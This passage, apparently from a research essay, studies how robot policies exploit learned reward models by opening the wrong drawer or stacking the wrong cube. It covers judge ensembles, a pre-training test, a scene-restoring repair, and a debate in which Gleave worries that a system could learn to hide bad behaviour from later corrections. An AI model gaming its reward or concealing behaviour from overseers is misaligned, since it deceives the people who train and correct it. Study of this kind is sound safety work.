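while the judges' disagreement depends only on Var(u). Adding judges shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. Nor can the scores alone reveal a shared error. If every judge scores the upper drawer as highly as the middle one, the scores look exactly as they would if both drawers really counted as success. Somebody has to supply outside information about which drawer the instruction meant.

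They also calculate a limit on how much a search can gain from the remaining error. If v is the variance of the averaged error, and large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian curve, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v · log K), apart from a constant offset. With 5,040 candidates and one judge, the limit is 4.1 times the standard deviation of that judge's error. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 would reduce it to 2.2, and infinitely many to 1.9. The limit applies to picking one candidate from a set, so it is only a rough guide to training a policy.

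*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic result, proving that averaging reward models reduces exploitation. The proof draws the models from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. Averaging removes errors that vary between runs, but an error that the training data cause in every run would remain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems while several models judged its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

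The published averages for the drawer task allow a rough test of combining two reward models. On the same initial executions, Robometer gives wrong-object failures an average of 0.61 and all executions 0.32, while RoboReward-8B gives them 0.95 and 0.79. Averaging the two models' scores gives 0.78 for wrong-object failures and 0.56 overall. The wrong drawer still scores well above the average, so training on the combined score would probably still make it more common. *SOLE-R1* found that all the robot reward models it tested sometimes missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave moderate scores to scenes that merely resembled the goal, such as an object close to its target.

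Disagreement between reward models is a better sign of low quality when outputs are strange. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with the quality of text responses was only −0.05 for ordinary responses but −0.70 for those their attack produced, partly because the attack searches for responses on which the two models disagree. A robot that neatly opens the wrong drawer looks much like one that succeeds, so it may cause little disagreement. An ensemble and a noisy channel probably protect against many of the same odd, fragile exploits, so using both may add less protection than an engineer would expect.

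### What a person can see

People often notice mistakes that reward models miss. Lee and colleagues examined the errors of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind robotics model, and called them "easy for humans to catch". In one video, the robot ended up holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel, and the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot pulled a drawer open as instructed, and the model scored it only 2.

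Broad exploits are also often present before training begins. The initial drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of executions, so a person who watched 30 executions would have a 99% chance of seeing this at least once. If the failure occurred in 1% of executions, the chance would be 26%. A narrow exploit that training builds up gradually might not appear in the initial policy at all.

Some broad exploits fool people, such as the simulated hand that appeared from the camera's angle to grasp an object but didn't. People also have to be watching to catch an exploit. One training run on a drawer task has 5,040 executions, and engineers use learned rewards so that nobody has to label them all.

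### A test before training

Luo and colleagues propose a test that needs labels only for the initial policy's executions:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test set.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the executions with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

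The test takes 120 to 512 executions. In a simulator, the program can label them from the objects' positions, and on a real robot a person can label them from the videos. When the researchers applied the test to 120 real trials of the initial policy, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials. This is a clear warning, but nobody then trained on the robot to confirm it.

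The researchers ran the test in nine studies. For drawers, they compared wrong-object failures with all executions, and for stacking with correct stacks.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
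| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
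| Stacking, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held, if a rise counts as an increase only when it is larger than under the true signal. The repaired drawer reward produced the same small rise as the true signal, so it doesn't count as an increase. The researchers made seven predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the two drawer layouts, afterwards. The studies share tasks, starting policies and one research team, so the seven correct predictions are weaker evidence against luck than seven independent trials would be. The test also predicts only the direction of the change, not its size. Robometer's published recipe put the wrong drawer only 0.07 above the average, but wrong-object failures rose by 11 points.

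The stacking studies are the strongest evidence. In the first, training against Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. The second used the same cubes, camera and arm but swapped the positions of the target and the decoy, and the same training eliminated wrong-object stacks. The action channel was equally noisy and narrow in both cases, and Robometer happened to give higher scores to whatever the robot stacked from one of the two positions.

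The choice of comparison in step 4 matters a great deal. If the researchers had compared the decoy stacks with all executions instead of target stacks, the test would have given false alarms for both the swapped cubes and the two decoy colours. An engineer who used this simpler comparison in all nine studies would have been right in seven and missed no real problem.

The test misses behaviour that the initial policy never produces. It also misses failures that nobody thinks to label, such as those that replaced wrong-drawer failures in some runs with LIV.

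### Putting the other objects back

When the test gives a warning, gentler training doesn't solve the problem. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40, so stopping early would have reduced both the exploit and the improvement. The researchers also tried subtracting the score Robometer gives when the instruction names the upper drawer. Because Robometer hardly distinguishes between the drawers, this made the ranking worse, with an AUROC of 0.19 between successes and wrong-object failures.

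Their repair changes the pictures instead. After each simulated episode, the program restores the saved scene for each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and redraws the frame. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed, so there is nothing to reward.

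In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had reached 69%, three runs with the repaired reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, the repaired reward did about as well as the true signal. On the physical arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores, and succeeded about as often.

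Two controls show that the fix depends on returning the objects. Redrawing the final scene without moving anything still left 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 executions. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes.

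The repair needs a simulator, because nobody can move a real drawer back in a recorded video. It also needs a list of the objects named in the instruction, and it doesn't move the robot, so an arm that blocks the camera's view would still block it. For real videos, an alternative is a classifier trained on labelled outcomes. The researchers trained one on 384 drawer executions with labels from the simulator, though a person could supply such labels by watching videos. When they multiplied the classifier's output by Robometer's score, success on the second layout rose by 15.5 points, with no clear change in wrong-object failures.

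### Correcting the reward model as exploits appear

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that training schemes will fail if the main system exploits the models that help train it. The essay prompted an exchange about how serious the problem is when people keep correcting the reward model.

One critic argued that ordinary training with human feedback already tolerates faults in the reward model, because people mark down each exploit as it appears and the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy does. On this view, a weak reward model requires more labels but isn't dangerous. The critic added that larger models seem to need fewer labels, and that the penalty for moving away from the initial policy limits how far an exploit can go between corrections.

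Adam Gleave, who helped write the essay and worked on the attacks on KataGo, agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but replied that this could take too many corrections to be practical. The number might grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one, or only linearly if each correction also covers similar cases. If it grows exponentially, people might as well score the policy directly. He pointed out that networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples after years of research on training against them. He also worried that rewarding bad behaviour for a while could teach a system to hide it from later corrections. The critic thought this was unlikely to matter much.

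Both sides assume that people can recognize an exploit when they see it, which is mostly true of broad exploits on robots. There may also be relatively few kinds of exploit on robots, because physical limits remove the fragile ones, and this favours the critic. The text experiments of Bukharin and colleagues also support the critic. After two rounds of retraining on examples from their attack, policies could train three times as long before they started to exploit the reward model. But the attack finds only responses that a second model scores badly, so it would tend to miss errors that both models share.

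The drawer results give some support to Gleave's side, because training on videos paired with the wrong instruction did not teach Robometer to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object in the same scene. The dispute depends on whether a few such examples would teach a reward model to check the object in general or only to recognize those particular drawers.

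Correcting the reward may also fail to remove behavior the policy has already learned. Before the second drawer experiment, an update based on Robometer's scores had raised the starting policy's wrong-object failures from 1 to 7 in 32 executions. Further training on the true signal barely reduced these failures, by 1.6 ± 2.9 points. The true signal had no special penalty for opening the wrong drawer, so a stronger correction might have worked better. Gleave suggested returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and retraining it with the new reward model. This would discard what the policy had learned from the faulty model, but it would require more training and probably more labels.

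### Drawers and cubes

None of these experiments measured serious harm. The robots opened the wrong drawer or stacked the wrong cube, mistakes a person could fix in seconds. The experiments are good evidence that an exploit can persist on real hardware and that a rising success rate can hide it, but they provide little evidence of how much harm it would do in a kitchen, a hospital or a factory.

Breadth also doesn't make an exploit severe. In one example from FAR.AI's essay, a self-driving car earns 1 point for reaching its destination, 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers, and −10 for crashing. Circling is reliable and earns more reward than finishing the trip, but the passengers lose only time because the reward still penalizes crashes correctly. A much rarer exploit would be worse if the reward model failed to penalize crashes. An engineer who wants to limit harm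 therefore has to test how the reward model scores the most damaging mistakes the robot could make, including those too rare to appear in a few hundred trial runs.
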